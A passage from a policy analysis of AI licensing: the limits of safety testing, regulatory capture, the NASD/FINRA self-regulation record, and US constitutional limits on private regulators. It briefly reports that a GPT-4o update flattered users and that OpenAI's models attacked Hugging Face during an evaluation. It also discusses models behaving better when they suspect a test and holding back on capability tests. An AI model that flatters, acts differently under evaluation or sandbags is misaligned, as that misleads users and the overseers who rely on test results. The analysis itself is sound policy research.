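Tests of ability have a different problem. They become saturated, meaning that the best models score so high that the test can no longer separate them. *Virology Capabilities Test* (2025) reports that virologists correctly answered 22% of difficult laboratory questions in their own specialties, while OpenAI's o3 model answered 44%. Once every new model beats the experts, a pass mark on such a test would block all of them or none.

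A high score also doesn't prove that a model would help a beginner in a real laboratory. The closest study to a drug trial on this question is *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026). Researchers randomly assigned 153 novices to work with either AI models or the internet alone on laboratory tasks resembling the steps of making a virus. About 5% of the AI group completed the core tasks, compared with 7% of the internet group, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The AI group did somewhat better on most individual tasks.

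This is only mildly reassuring about the models of mid-2025. When so few people succeed, a trial needs to be very large. By a standard calculation, a trial would need about 630 participants to have an 80% chance of detecting that AI had doubled the success rate. The laboratory work also took a summer, and by the time the results came out the following February, developers had released stronger models. A drug company can spend years on a phase 3 trial because the drug does not change in the meantime.

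### Models that change, and models used before approval

Every copy of Model A's weights is identical, which is an advantage over aircraft, because a factory can make mistakes when building a good design. But the developer can alter the model at any time. In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, and it began to flatter users and agree with almost anything they wrote. The company's tests had looked good, although some of its expert testers had felt something was slightly off. OpenAI began to withdraw the update three days after releasing it.

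The FDA has partly addressed this problem for medical devices that contain AI. A manufacturer can describe the changes it plans to make and how it will test each one, and the FDA's approval then covers those changes. An AI regulator could let Model A's developer update the model's filters weekly under such a plan but require a new review for further training in biology. Someone would still have to check that the changes stayed within the plan, given what Boeing did with MCAS.

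Drug and aircraft regulators also control what happens before approval, through rules on human trials and test flights. Most plans for AI put the review just before release, when the developer's staff may already have been using the model for months. Testing can also be dangerous. OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face during an evaluation, so a review of the finished product would have come too late to prevent the attack.

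### Models that suspect a test

In a good drug trial, patients don't know whether they are getting the drug or a placebo, so their expectations can't distort the result. Hiding a test from an AI model is harder, because the model may recognize that a task looks like a test. If Model A recognized a task as a likely check on whether it behaves as its developer intends, it might behave better than with customers.

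Good behaviour in such a test is therefore limited evidence of how the model will behave in actual use. The problem is smaller for tests of ability, such as the biology test. A model can't fake knowledge it lacks, so Model A's high score would still count against it. But a low score could mean that the model held back or that the testers asked poor questions.

*Loss of Oversight* (Taylor, Heitmann et al., 2026) uses interviews with 25 experts from AI companies, governments, nonprofits and universities to examine how such checks might get harder as AI advances. It covers audits before release, monitoring during use and investigations after something goes wrong. A licence based only on audits before release would provide no other safeguard if those audits stopped working.

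### What 30 days can establish

The June executive order and Hassabis's plan would both give testers up to 30 days with a model. The FDA has ten months to review evidence that a company has spent years collecting, but AI testers would often have to collect much of the evidence and judge it within those 30 days.

| Question about Model A | What a 30-day review can show | What it would leave open |
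|---|---|---|
| Does it have a known dangerous ability? | A high score is good evidence that it does | A low score may mean that the testers missed something |
| Do its filters work? | Testers can find weaknesses for the developer to fix | Whether other weaknesses remain |
| Could it help a novice make a weapon? | Experts can judge its answers | What novices could do with it in a laboratory |
| Does it behave as intended? | Bad behaviour is a clear warning | Whether it behaves as well outside a test |
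| Are its weights secure? | Inspectors can check the defences and try to break in | Whether a foreign intelligence service could succeed |
| Will later versions be safe? | Only whether the developer has a sensible plan for changes | How each new version behaves |

In a month, testers can show that a model is dangerous much more easily than they can show that it is safe. Suppose they send Model A's filters 30,000 dangerous requests and the filters stop every one. By a common statistical rule, the true failure rate could still be as high as 3 in 30,000, or one in 10,000. If users made 50,000 such requests a year, up to five could get through. This estimate assumes that real requests resemble the test ones, but a determined attacker would look for requests that nobody had tested.

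Some dangers also take longer than a month to find, as GPT-4's testers discovered.

The FDA normally has 30 days to object to a company's plan for a drug's first human trials before they can start. That is enough time to decide whether a small, closely watched trial can begin, and a short AI review could support a similar decision. Model A might go first to a few hundred verified biologists, while the developer records what they ask and what gets past the filters, and then to more customers if the results are good. The early releases of Mythos and GPT-5.6 to selected partners were a rough version of this, though the government published no rules on what anyone had to learn before the wider release. Model B can't be released in stages like this because it is open-weight.

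## Whether industry would control its regulator

If Model A goes first to a few hundred biologists, someone later has to read the records and decide whether everyone else can have it. Government officials may not understand the records well enough. An engineer on loan from an AI company would, but that company also decides the engineer's next promotion. In a policy brief for Mila, a Canadian AI research institute, von Knebel writes that regulators struggle to hire specialists because private companies pay more, but that a regulator may end up serving those companies if they become the only judges of the facts.

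### What regulatory capture is

The best-known theory of capture comes from the economist George Stigler. *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971) argues that industries usually seek out regulation and that it operates mainly for their benefit. If a rule costs each of 100 million customers a dollar and gives ten companies $10 million each, the companies have far more reason to lobby for it than any customer has to fight it. One of Stigler's examples was the Civil Aeronautics Board, which had not allowed any new major airline to start up since the board's creation in 1938.

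Stigler was mostly concerned with rules that keep out competitors. Later researchers added the opposite case, in which companies get rules that are too weak or that nobody enforces. *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* (Wei, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) uses a definition that covers both. Under that definition, capture occurs when industry influence leads to a policy that harms the public interest. A bad rule that officials came up with on their own is not capture, and neither is lobbying that leads to a good rule.

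Wei and colleagues list 15 channels of influence and interviewed 17 experts from universities, government and civil society about AI policy. The table shows the six channels that came up most often, with invented examples.

| Channel | Interviews | How it might help Model A's developer |
|---|---|---|
| Setting the agenda | 15 | Its own biology test becomes the standard one |
| Advocacy | 13 | Its lobbyists get updated models exempted from review |
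| Influence over academics | 10 | It funds research on risks that its model doesn't have |
| Control of information | 9 | It shows officials its filters' successes and not their failures |
| Status | 7 | Officials defer to its famous scientists |
| Influence over the media | 7 | Reporters who need access to its staff write gentler stories |

The six channels do not include campaign donations or job offers, which many people think of first. But the counts show how many experts mentioned a channel, not how well it works, and none of the experts represented the industry.

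The experts mainly feared that capture would lead to weak rules or none at all. *Law Proofing the Future* argues that AI may be especially prone to capture because the technology changes fast, companies know more than regulators, and a few companies hold most of the resources. Ball doubts that technology companies want rules that shut out competitors, since they have rarely lobbied for such rules in recent decades. He worries more about lawyers, doctors, teachers and media companies, who could press a central AI regulator to protect their work from AI. An industry-run body might resist these groups better than a public agency would, but only because the AI industry, itself a strong interest group, would already be inside it.

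### Lobbying and election money

US law requires companies to disclose their lobbying spending. Issue One's *Lobbying Disclosures Reveal Big Tech Spends More Than $230,000 per Day* (2026) found that 11 large technology companies and their trade associations spent $41.8 million from January to June 2026, 10% more than a year earlier. Six of the companies paid 324 lobbyists in the second quarter, or about three for every five members of Congress. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of Nvidia also sit on the White House's AI advisory council.

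Much of this lobbying was about other subjects, such as children's safety online. Spending by OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia is a better guide to lobbying on AI policy. It came to about $7.5 million in the third quarter, 61% more than a year before, according to POGO's *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists*. Even that total combines companies that want stricter rules with companies that don't.

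The election money was divided too. Stan (2026), in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*, reported that AI super PACs, campaign groups that can raise unlimited sums, spent $79 million on 68 congressional seats in 2026. The largest network, Leading the Future, wants light regulation and a national law that overrides state ones. Its donors include OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and the founders of the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz. Public First, a rival network with significant backing from Anthropic, wants stronger safeguards. Sledge (2026), in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, reported that Anthropic gave millions of dollars to a nonprofit linked to Public First on the condition that the money not go to elections.

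The networks' biggest contest was a Democratic primary in New York. Leading the Future spent over $8.1 million against Alex Bores, a co-author of the state's RAISE Act, and Public First spent about $15 million for him. Bores lost to another candidate who campaigned on AI safety. In November, Leading the Future also lost the competitive race on which it spent the most.

This money had little obvious effect on voters. It may still worry politicians who don't want to be the next target, an effect that wouldn't be visible in election results. Few voters follow the details of a testing rule as closely as a Senate race, so Stigler would expect companies to have more success influencing the rule.

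### How stockbrokers regulated themselves

American stockbrokers have regulated themselves under federal supervision since the 1930s. This is the longest test of the design that Thomas, Google and Hassabis want to adapt. The Securities Exchange Act of 1934 let the stock exchanges largely govern themselves. A 1938 law did the same for brokers who traded outside the exchanges, and they formed the National Association of Securities Dealers (NASD), which became FINRA in 2007. William O. Douglas, an early SEC chairman quoted by the Cato Institute, said the government would keep a shotgun behind the door, "loaded, well oiled, cleaned", and hope never to use it.

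By 1975 Congress had decided that the threat of SEC intervention was not enough. It gave the SEC more power to review the self-regulators' rules and disciplinary decisions, change the rules and enforce the law directly. The Cato Institute expects an AI self-regulator to drift towards government control in the same way. But the SEC's new powers did not prevent the NASD's worst known failure, which came to light almost 20 years later.

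The NASD owned and regulated the Nasdaq stock market. Nasdaq dealers, called market makers, offered to buy a share at one price and sell it at a slightly higher one, and they profited from the difference, or spread. Most prices moved in eighths of a dollar, so a spread could be as narrow as 12.5 cents. *Why Do NASDAQ Market Makers Avoid Odd-Eighth Quotes?* (Christie and Schultz, 1994) examined 100 heavily traded shares and found that for 70 of them, including Apple, dealers almost never quoted a price with an odd eighth, such as $20⅛. If every price is a multiple of a quarter, the spread can't be less than 25 cents. An investor who bought and later sold 1,000 shares would lose $250 to the spread instead of $125.

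Christie and Schultz asked whether the dealers were tacitly colluding. Newspapers reported the finding on 26 and 27 May 1994. On the second day, dealers in Microsoft, Cisco and Amgen sharply increased their use of odd eighths, and average spreads fell by nearly half, according to Christie, Harris and Schultz (1994), in *Why Did NASDAQ Market Makers Stop Avoiding Odd-Eighth Quotes?*

Godek's *Why Nasdaq market makers avoid odd-eighth quotes* (1996) disputes the collusion theory and attributes the pattern to brokers' practice of sending orders to preferred dealers. That does not easily explain why the prices changed so suddenly. The SEC also had thousands of hours of traders' recorded phone calls, and found that dealers had harassed or refused to trade with others who broke the convention. According to the Federal Register (1996), the Justice Department sued a group of dealers for price fixing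 in July 1996, though it found no evidence that all of them had made an explicit agreement.

### What the NASD knew

The SEC's 1996 report on the NASD found that the organization had known about the practice since at least 1990. In June 1990, a member of one of its committees described the practice as an "ethic", and two others said that a dealer who narrowed a spread would get phone calls asking why. The committee left the matter to a trade association. In 1992, a senior NASD executive wrote a memo recommending that the organization protect dealers who offered better prices from harassment. Top managers received the memo but did not investigate. After the 1994 study, the NASD publicly denied the problem and sponsored research to discredit the finding. Its contract with one outside economist let it block publication for $1,000.

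Member firms always had a majority on the NASD's board. Committees of brokers also decided whether its staff could bring a disciplinary case, and then judged the case. Under pressure from market makers, who disliked an automatic system for small orders, the NASD pursued firms that used it. It was much more lenient with market makers who refused to trade at their advertised prices. From 1991 to 1994 it brought six formal cases of this kind against larger firms, and in 1995, while the SEC was investigating, it brought 13.

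The NASD could therefore be aggressive, but mostly against people its strongest members disliked. An AI SRO could fail in the same way by treating start-ups harshly and its largest members leniently, and counting its fines would not reveal the problem.

The NASD settled without admitting or denying the findings. It gave people from outside the industry a majority on its board, separated its regulatory arm from the stock market, and took away the committees' power to veto prosecutions. It also committed $100 million over five years to better surveillance and enforcement. The SEC required an outside consultant to check compliance for three years (*SEC Comes Down Hard on Parent of Nasdaq*, Los Angeles Times). New trading rules in 1997 made dealers compete with prices on other electronic networks (Simaan, Weaver and Whitcomb, 2003).

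The SEC acknowledged that it shared responsibility for overseeing the market. A study of price data by two academics finally forced action. If an AI SRO made Model A's biology test too easy, outsiders would have no comparable data to analyse unless the law required the SRO to publish the scores. Those scores are also among the results a government would most want to keep secret.

### FINRA's record since the reforms

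In December 2008, Bernard Madoff, a former chairman of Nasdaq and former member of the NASD's board, admitted that his investment business was a fraud. Customers' statements showed about $65 billion that did not exist. FINRA and the NASD had inspected his brokerage firm for years without finding the fraud, and FINRA later said it had no authority over the advisory business where it took place. The SEC also missed the fraud, despite six substantial complaints over 16 years. Its inspector general found that its staff had never properly checked with an outside party whether Madoff's trades were real. The case shows the danger of trusting a respected insider, but gives little reason to think a public agency would have been less trusting.

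Mark Egan, Gregor Matvos and Amit Seru studied ten years of FINRA's public records in *The Market for Financial Adviser Misconduct* (2019). About 7% of financial advisers had a record of misconduct, such as a customer complaint that ended in a settlement. These advisers were five times as likely as the average adviser to commit new misconduct. About half of those caught lost their jobs, but 44% of those who did had another job in the industry within a year. FINRA can bar people from the business, so it evidently tolerates much misconduct. But the study did not compare FINRA with a government regulator, and it depended on records that FINRA makes public.

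Kahn reports more recent complaints. A former head of enforcement at FINRA said that some large brokerages find it cheaper to pay occasional fines than to follow the rules. In the first year that FINRA could label high-risk firms "restricted", it labelled none. A consulting firm that advises securities lawyers thought at least 13 firms deserved the label.

### Rating agencies and accountants

Credit-rating agencies show what can happen when a company chooses and pays the people who judge it. Investors originally paid for bond ratings. In 1970 Moody's began charging the companies that issued the bonds instead, and Standard & Poor's did the same in 1974. John Jiang, Mary Harris Stanford and Yuan Xie compared the two agencies' ratings of the same bonds in *Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?* (2012). While only Moody's charged issuers, its ratings were higher on average than Standard &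 Poor's. Once Standard & Poor's also charged issuers, its ratings rose and the difference disappeared.

The consequences were much worse with the complicated mortgage securities of the 2000s. A bank that disliked one agency's rating could take its business to another. The government's Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission found that Moody's later downgraded 83% of the mortgage securities it had given its top rating in 2006. Inaccurate models and falling house prices also contributed, so payment does not explain all of those mistakes.

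Accountants lost much of their power to regulate themselves after the energy company Enron collapsed in 2001. Enron had paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, $25 million for auditing and $27 million for other work in one year. The large accounting firms had inspected each other through peer review, and none had ever failed a review. In 2002 Congress created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) to inspect auditors, set standards and punish violations. Exactly two of its five members must be or have been certified accountants. Its money comes mainly from fees on listed companies, not from the auditors it inspects, and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) supervises it.

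Some evidence suggests that these inspections help. Phillip Lamoreaux (2016) compared foreign auditors whose governments allowed PCAOB inspections with others whose governments did not. Auditors that could face an inspection were more likely to warn that a client might go out of business or had weak financial controls.

The PCAOB also weakens Thomas's argument that Congress gives high pay and dependable industry money only to SROs. It is legally a private nonprofit, but auditors don't elect its members, and for most of its history its chair has earned over $500,000 a year. A similar board for AI could pay well enough to hire engineers without giving AI companies seats.

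### What governments can test now

Congress set aside up to $10 million in the 2026 fiscal year for CAISI, the American government's civilian testing body. That would pay for at most ten engineers at the $1 million a year that Thomas considers realistic. OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia together spent three-quarters of that amount on lobbying in three months. CAISI's staff has numbered in the dozens, and ordinary federal salaries are capped just below $200,000. The NSA, which took over some of the work in June, has far more money and staff but is much more secretive.

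Britain's AI Security Institute suggests that a government can do better. In 2025 it had about £66 million a year and more than 100 technical staff, and it advertised research jobs at up to roughly £145,000. The largest AI companies pay far more, but the institute has still recruited senior researchers from OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Interesting work and public service evidently make up for some of the difference. However, the institute is not a regulator, and it depends on developers' consent for early access to their models.

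The European Union's AI Office, which does have regulatory powers, had about 125 employees in 2025, but they were responsible for much more than frontier models. Some of its technical jobs started at around €4,000 a month before allowances. If Model A's developer disputed a test result, it could send more specialists to the meeting than the AI Office could.

More money would help all three bodies, and the amounts are small for a government, but access to models is harder to secure with money. An expert who can't study Model A with its filters removed has to rely on the developer's account, so a public agency without a legal right to test models would depend on companies for information no matter how well it paid its staff.

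### Whether the rules protect large companies

Getting a licence would be harder for start-ups and open-source developers than for OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, which, as Axios points out, already have the lawyers, security teams and government contacts. Thomas's reply that the cost is tiny compared with that of frontier computing works for his own threshold of 10^26 FLOP, which excludes Model B, but not for a law that starts at 10^25. Model A took about 265 million A100-hours, which would cost $265 million at a dollar an hour. If the safety file, tests and legal work cost $20 million, they would add about 8%. Model B needed only $45 million of computing at the same price, so the same work would add about 45%. Chips rarely run at their rated speed, so real training would cost more and both percentages would be lower, but Model B's would still be about six times Model A's.

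Europe's privacy law, the GDPR, shows that a rule can favour large companies even when they didn't ask for it. *Privacy and Market Concentration* (2023), by Garrett Johnson, Scott Shriver and Samuel Goldberg, found that a week after the law took effect in 2018, websites used 15% fewer outside technology suppliers. The market had also become 17% more concentrated, because smaller suppliers lost the most business. The number of suppliers recovered by the end of that year. The case is an imperfect guide to AI because websites could easily switch suppliers.

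Lower fees for smaller companies would reduce the direct cost, and a deadline for each review would limit the delay. Neither would help a start-up if the test suited only its largest competitors' products. Thomas wants start-ups that build frontier models to join the SRO partly so they can object to such rules.

### Which safeguards might work

An independent majority on the board would prevent the industry from outvoting everyone else. But in 1995 a review led by the former senator Warren Rudman found that the NASD was still run largely by "a host of committees", and called the one with the most influence over Nasdaq "a dealers' committee". Thomas would also lend company engineers to the committees that draft rules. His plan is safer than the old NASD because separate staff would investigate violations. But a board member who sees only the finished biology test may not realize that the committee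 left out the hardest questions. Publishing a committee's rejected proposals, except those that must stay secret, would give outsiders a chance to notice such omissions. The law would also have to specify the board's composition, since FINRA is now trying to undo its own public majority.

A levy on computing providers would stop Model A's developer from threatening to withhold its dues. But several of the largest providers, including Google, Microsoft and Amazon, also build models or own shares in companies that do, so the industry would still supply much of the money. The history of rating agencies suggests that the worst problem is letting a company choose whom it pays. A compulsory levy avoids that, as do drug companies' fees to the FDA. The remaining risk is that the industry would lobby Congress to keep the levy low.

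Staggered terms of more than four years would keep a single president from replacing the whole board, but only if nobody could dismiss its members early. PCAOB members have staggered five-year terms, but the SEC removed the chairman in 2021. Thomas's rule that only the SRO's own board can remove a governor would prevent this, but it would also protect a board that had become too friendly with the companies.

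Bans on moving between the regulator and the companies address a real danger. In 2015 the accounting firm KPMG hired a PCAOB employee who brought a confidential list of the KPMG audits the board planned to inspect. Others later leaked more lists, and KPMG paid a $50 million penalty in 2019. The prospect of a future job can also affect decisions without anyone committing a crime. Haris Tabakovic and Thomas Wollmann found in 2018 that US patent examiners granted more patents to firms that later hired them. Research on SEC lawyers has found some evidence that the prospect of an industry job makes them tougher, perhaps because winning tough cases makes a lawyer more attractive to employers.

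A long ban would also make it harder to hire experts. Suppose an engineer who could earn $1 million a year at an AI company had to wait two years after leaving the regulator, and earned $300,000 a year elsewhere. The ban would cost that engineer $1.4 million. The Trump administration replaced its first choice to run CAISI because of that person's past work for Anthropic. If every regulator applied that standard, few people who had built a frontier model could test one for the government. A better rule might keep staff away from the models of recent or prospective employers and pay them during a shorter wait.

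Wei and colleagues offer no remedy for cultural capture, in which regulators adopt the views of people they admire or know socially. Rules about money and jobs would not stop an examiner from sharing the developers' assumptions about which risks are serious. The Cato Institute suggests that several specialized private evaluators, each under a different federal agency, could check one another's work. A biology evaluator under the health department might notice a danger that software engineers had dismissed. Developers might look for the most lenient evaluator, so CAISI would set minimum tests for all evaluators. It would need a much larger technical staff to do this.

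## Constitutional limits on licences and private regulators in the United States

The Constitution limits how much power Congress could give those evaluators, or any other private body that regulates AI. A private regulator has to work under a government agency, and a June 2026 Supreme Court decision lets the president dismiss the heads of most such agencies at will. A public licensing agency would avoid some of the legal objections to a private one, but courts might treat its refusal to let a company publish a model as censorship.

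### Private bodies with government power

The private nondelegation doctrine bars Congress from giving government power to a private body unless a government agency can approve, reject or change what that body does, as Sidley's *Securities Enforcement and Regulatory Update* (2024) explains. In *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025), the Supreme Court let the Federal Communications Commission use a private company to help calculate what telephone companies owe to a public fund. The commission could revise the figures before they took effect, and the company was "just doing arithmetic". An AI self-regulatory organization, by contrast, would make a policy choice when it decided how safe a model has to be.

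The closest test so far concerns horse racing. A 2020 law lets a private nonprofit, the Horseracing Integrity and Safety Authority, write and enforce national rules on doping and track safety under the oversight of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC). In 2022 the Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi, struck down the authority's rulemaking because the FTC could not reject a rule just for being bad policy. When people objected to a rule on horseshoes, the FTC replied that it had no power to question the authority's views. Congress then let the FTC change the rules, and the court accepted this fix.

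The court still objected to how the authority enforces its rules. On 11 June 2026, Judge Duncan (2026) held in *National Horsemen's Benevolent and Protective Association v. Black* that the authority could not lawfully investigate people, search their property, fine them and sue them without asking the FTC. The FTC could cancel a fine afterwards, but Duncan thought that was too late. He argued that if a city let car enthusiasts stop speeding drivers and write tickets, the enthusiasts would be enforcing the law even if the police reviewed the fines.

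The Sixth Circuit, another federal appeals court, had upheld the same system in December 2025. It found that the authority "yields to FTC supervision" in enforcement as well as rulemaking, according to Bloomberg Law's *Sixth Circuit Again Finds Horseracing Safety Law Constitutional* (2025). In the court's view, the FTC could write rules to restrain the authority's searches and subpoenas. In May 2026, Oklahoma and others asked the Supreme Court to review that decision, according to the docket of *Oklahoma v. United States* (2026). The government's August reply, *Brief for the Federal Respondents* (Sauer, Shumate and colleagues, 2026), describes the authority as a body that proposes rules and assists the FTC.

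### Why FINRA has mostly won

In 2023 FINRA tried to expel a brokerage firm, Alpine Securities, through a fast-track procedure. In a preliminary ruling in November 2024, the federal appeals court in Washington barred FINRA from expelling Alpine until the SEC had fully reviewed the decision or the deadline for requesting a review had passed, according to Stradley Ronon's *D.C. Circuit Ruling*. The court singled out expulsion because an expelled firm has to close its securities business and a later win at the SEC cannot undo that, according to Notice & Comment, a blog of the *Yale Journal on Regulation*.

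Alpine lost most of the rest of its case on 23 April 2026. Judge Beryl Howell held that FINRA is a private body that "is subordinate to the SEC" at every stage, according to AltsWire's *Court Dismisses Alpine's Constitutional Challenge to FINRA Authority*. She also said Alpine would have to raise its claim to a jury trial directly in an appeals court, according to Bloomberg Law's *Finra Gets Brokers' Challenge to Enforcement Power Tossed* (2026). Alpine plans to appeal. Shumaker's *FINRA Under Fire* (2026) reports that other firms sued in Delaware the same month, arguing that a public complaint from FINRA can cut off a broker's access to the market before the SEC gets involved.

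Duncan noted that the SEC, unlike the FTC with the racing authority, can enforce the rules itself, take away FINRA's role and remove its board members for cause. He did not decide whether FINRA is constitutional. Thomas's AI SRO would have a supervisor that can enforce the rules directly, which should help it in court. But only the SRO's own board could remove a governor, and Duncan counted the same arrangement against the racing authority.

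If an AI SRO took Model A off the market before the supervising agency had reviewed the case, the developer could make Alpine's argument, which would be strongest for a company with no other product. An SRO's refusal to approve a new model raises a harder problem. When a court suspends a broker's expulsion, the broker carries on as before, but suspending the refusal would let Model A go on sale with filters that the SRO thinks are too weak. Congress could avoid this by having the agency issue the refusal itself.

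### The Appointments Clause

The Appointments Clause requires the president to nominate, and the Senate to confirm, the most senior federal officers. Congress can let the president alone, a court or the head of a department appoint less senior ones. FINRA uses neither method to choose its governors. The Washington Legal Foundation, a free-market legal group, therefore considers both FINRA and a FINRA for AI unconstitutional, arguing that "the presidency can't be privatized". Berry (2026), in *Private Entities That Wield Public Power Aren't Exempt from the Appointments Clause*, similarly argues that the directors of a private body with government power must be appointed in the same way as federal officers.

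Duncan and Howell both rejected this argument. The Supreme Court held in *Lebron* (1995), a case about the passenger railway Amtrak, that a corporation is part of the government if the government created it by a special law, for public purposes, and keeps permanent power to appoint most of its directors. Duncan found that the racing authority met none of these conditions. Its founders had incorporated it in Delaware shortly before Congress passed the law, and it chooses its own directors.

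AI companies could copy this by setting up their SRO before Congress acted. Thomas's suggestion that Congress might name the first independent governors would be riskier. Congress cannot appoint federal officers, so those appointments would be invalid if a court decided that the SRO was part of the government. The accounting board created after Enron avoids this problem because the SEC appoints its members, but that brings the board closer to the president's control.

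### *Trump v. Slaughter* and the private board

Since 1914 the law had let presidents dismiss an FTC commissioner only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance. President Trump fired Commissioner Rebecca Slaughter in March 2025 without citing any of these grounds. On 29 June 2026 the Supreme Court ruled 6–3 for Trump and overruled *Humphrey's Executor*, the 1935 decision that had allowed such limits on dismissal, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026).

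The court preserved the Federal Reserve's independence the same day, as DLA Piper's *Supreme Court overrules Humphrey's Executor, upholds Federal Reserve independence* (2026) reports. An AI licensing agency would struggle to claim the same treatment. In an earlier order, the court linked the Federal Reserve's special status to the history of the first national banks, and an AI regulator has no comparable history.

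Thomas infers that a private board may now be more independent than any agency, since the president cannot dismiss its members. But under the private nondelegation doctrine, the board is lawful only if the supervising agency can overrule it, and the president can dismiss the head of that agency. A president who wanted to keep Model A off the market could therefore have the agency reverse the board's decision. Thomas would limit the agency's power to edit the SRO's rules, but the tighter those limits are, the more likely a court is to find that the SRO is not subordinate to the agency.

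A private board would still make political interference more visible. If its experts had approved Model A, the agency would have to overrule them openly and give reasons that a court could review. The SRO's advantage here is fairly small, because Congress could also require a public agency to publish its scientists' advice and explain any departure from it.

### Specialized bodies under existing agencies

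The Cato Institute argues that a loosely supervised private regulator uses public power without enough accountability, while tight supervision brings back the approvals, appeals and delays that self-regulation was supposed to avoid. If an SRO took two weeks to decide on Model A and the agency took another month to review the decision, the developer might have been better off with the agency alone.

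The institute would give its specialized evaluators only work that involves no coercion, such as developing and running tests and auditing developers. Besides the biology body under the health department, there might be a cyber body under the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency. The agency would make any decision to demand documents, punish a company or suspend a model, or would promptly review the decision before it took effect.

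Suppose Model A is already on sale, and the biology body finds that the model's filters miss 1% of dangerous requests. The body can recommend a fix at once, but it must refer any suspension to the health department, which has ten days to decide. If users make 50,000 dangerous requests a year, they will make about 1,400 in those ten days, and about 14 will get through. An immediate suspension would prevent that, but it would also cost the developer about $55 million in revenue if Model A is its only product, even if the finding turned out to be wrong.

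Temporary safeguards could reduce both problems. Model A could stay on sale but refuse all detailed biology questions until the department decided. Cato suggests that Congress decide in advance whether a model can stay available with such safeguards during an appeal, and which court would hear the case. Congress could also let the department suspend a model in an emergency and review the decision afterwards.

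This would probably satisfy Duncan's objection, since a public official would make the coercive decision. It would work less well if Model A passed its cyber review but failed its biology review, because retraining the model to fix one problem could create another, and both bodies might have to test it again. The health department would also need AI specialists to judge whether the filter test was sound. No existing agency is an obvious choice to evaluate the risk that a model escapes its developer's control, and Cato does not say who would.

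### Licences and free speech

Congress can give a public agency broad discretion over licences if the law gives the agency an "intelligible principle" to follow. The First Amendment may be a bigger obstacle. American courts are especially suspicious of prior restraints, which stop people from publishing something instead of punishing them afterwards. In 1971 the Supreme Court refused to block newspapers from printing the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War. But in 1979 a federal judge stopped *The Progressive* magazine from explaining how hydrogen bombs work, and the government dropped the case only after similar information had appeared elsewhere.

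Courts have not settled whether an AI model is speech. The best precedent for developers is *Bernstein*, in which a panel of federal appeals judges held in 1999 that requiring a licence to export encryption source code was a prior restraint, because programmers use code to exchange ideas. The court withdrew that opinion so that more judges could rehear the case, and the government loosened its rules before they did. Model weights are a harder case, because nobody can read billions of numbers as they would read source code, although researchers do study them. In 2025 a federal judge in Florida declined, at an early stage of a lawsuit, to treat a chatbot's output as speech.

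Model B's developer would have a stronger free-speech claim than Model A's, because it publishes its weights while Model A's developer sells a service. The strength of either claim would also depend on why the agency refused a licence. A court would almost certainly strike down a refusal based on a model's political opinions. If the agency refused a licence because Model A could help someone make a weapon, the agency could argue that it was regulating a dangerous product. The developer would reply that the result of the biology test depends on the content of the model's answers.

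If the courts treated licensing as censorship, a law would need the safeguards set out in *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), a Supreme Court case about film licences. Under that ruling, a censor who wanted to block a film had to act quickly, go to court and prove the case there. Anthropic's optional requirement that the agency get a court order would come close to this. H.R. 10538 would be more vulnerable because it keeps every covered model off the market until a department approves it.

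### What a refused developer is owed

The Fifth Amendment forbids the federal government to take away liberty or property without due process of law. A company that already holds a licence can normally demand notice, reasons and a chance to respond before an agency withdraws the licence. In an emergency, the agency can act first and hold a hearing soon afterwards, as food inspectors do when they seize spoiled meat. A company applying for its first licence has a weaker claim, unless the law requires the agency to approve every model that meets the criteria.

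Companies keep these rights even when the government relies on classified evidence. In 2014 a federal appeals court ruled for Ralls, a Chinese-owned company that President Obama had ordered to sell its wind farms near a Navy site. The court held that the government could withhold classified evidence but had to show Ralls the unclassified evidence and let the company respond. The letter about Fable, which gave no details of the security concern, would be hard to defend by that standard. However, a court might give a company less protection for future exports than for property it already owns.

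A developer could have fewer constitutional rights against an SRO than against an agency, because the Constitution restrains the government, not private bodies. In FINRA's *OHO Order 26-13* (2026), a hearing officer rejected a due-process argument and said that such claims depend on whether FINRA is a "state actor", a private body that the law treats as the government. Howell had already rejected Alpine's argument that FINRA is a state actor. Congress would therefore need to write notice, hearings and appeals into any law that created an AI SRO.

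Due process may also limit who sits on the SRO's board. In 1936 the Supreme Court struck down a law that let some coal companies set rules for their competitors. The racing authority survived a similar challenge because the law governing it bars people with a financial interest in the horses from its board. Under Thomas's plan, employees of rival companies could help decide Model A's appeal. Review by the supervising agency would reduce the legal risk, but requiring rivals to recuse themselves would reduce it further.

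### What a president can do without a new law

Presidents have no general power to license products. In 1952 the Supreme Court stopped President Truman from seizing steel mills during the Korean War because no law allowed it. A president who wants to control AI releases therefore has to use laws that Congress wrote for other purposes.

Export controls can restrict foreigners' access to a model, but they do not let the government forbid sales to Americans at home. The June letter stopped sales to Americans only because Anthropic could not check its users' nationality. A developer that could check reliably might keep serving Americans under a similar order. Export rules also generally exempt published technology, so they are a poor tool against Model B once its weights are public. Export controls appeal to an administration partly because Congress exempted export decisions from most of the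 ordinary rules for challenging an agency in court, though companies can still bring constitutional claims.

The Defense Production Act lets the president give government orders priority, allocate scarce resources for national defence and collect information from companies. President Biden used the last power in 2023 to make developers report large training runs. An aggressive administration might try to use the allocation power to redirect a developer's computing resources, but the act contains no clear power to forbid a release. The early SRO that Thomas proposes under the act would be voluntary, so it could not bind a developer that refused to join.

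Officials can also ask a company to hold back a model, as they asked OpenAI to do with GPT-5.6. In *NRA v. Vullo* (2024), the Supreme Court held that officials cannot use threats against private companies to suppress speech they dislike. To win under *Vullo*, OpenAI would have had to show that releasing a model is speech and that the request carried a threat. The delay lasted 13 days, and to challenge it OpenAI would have had to sue the administration that would review its next model.
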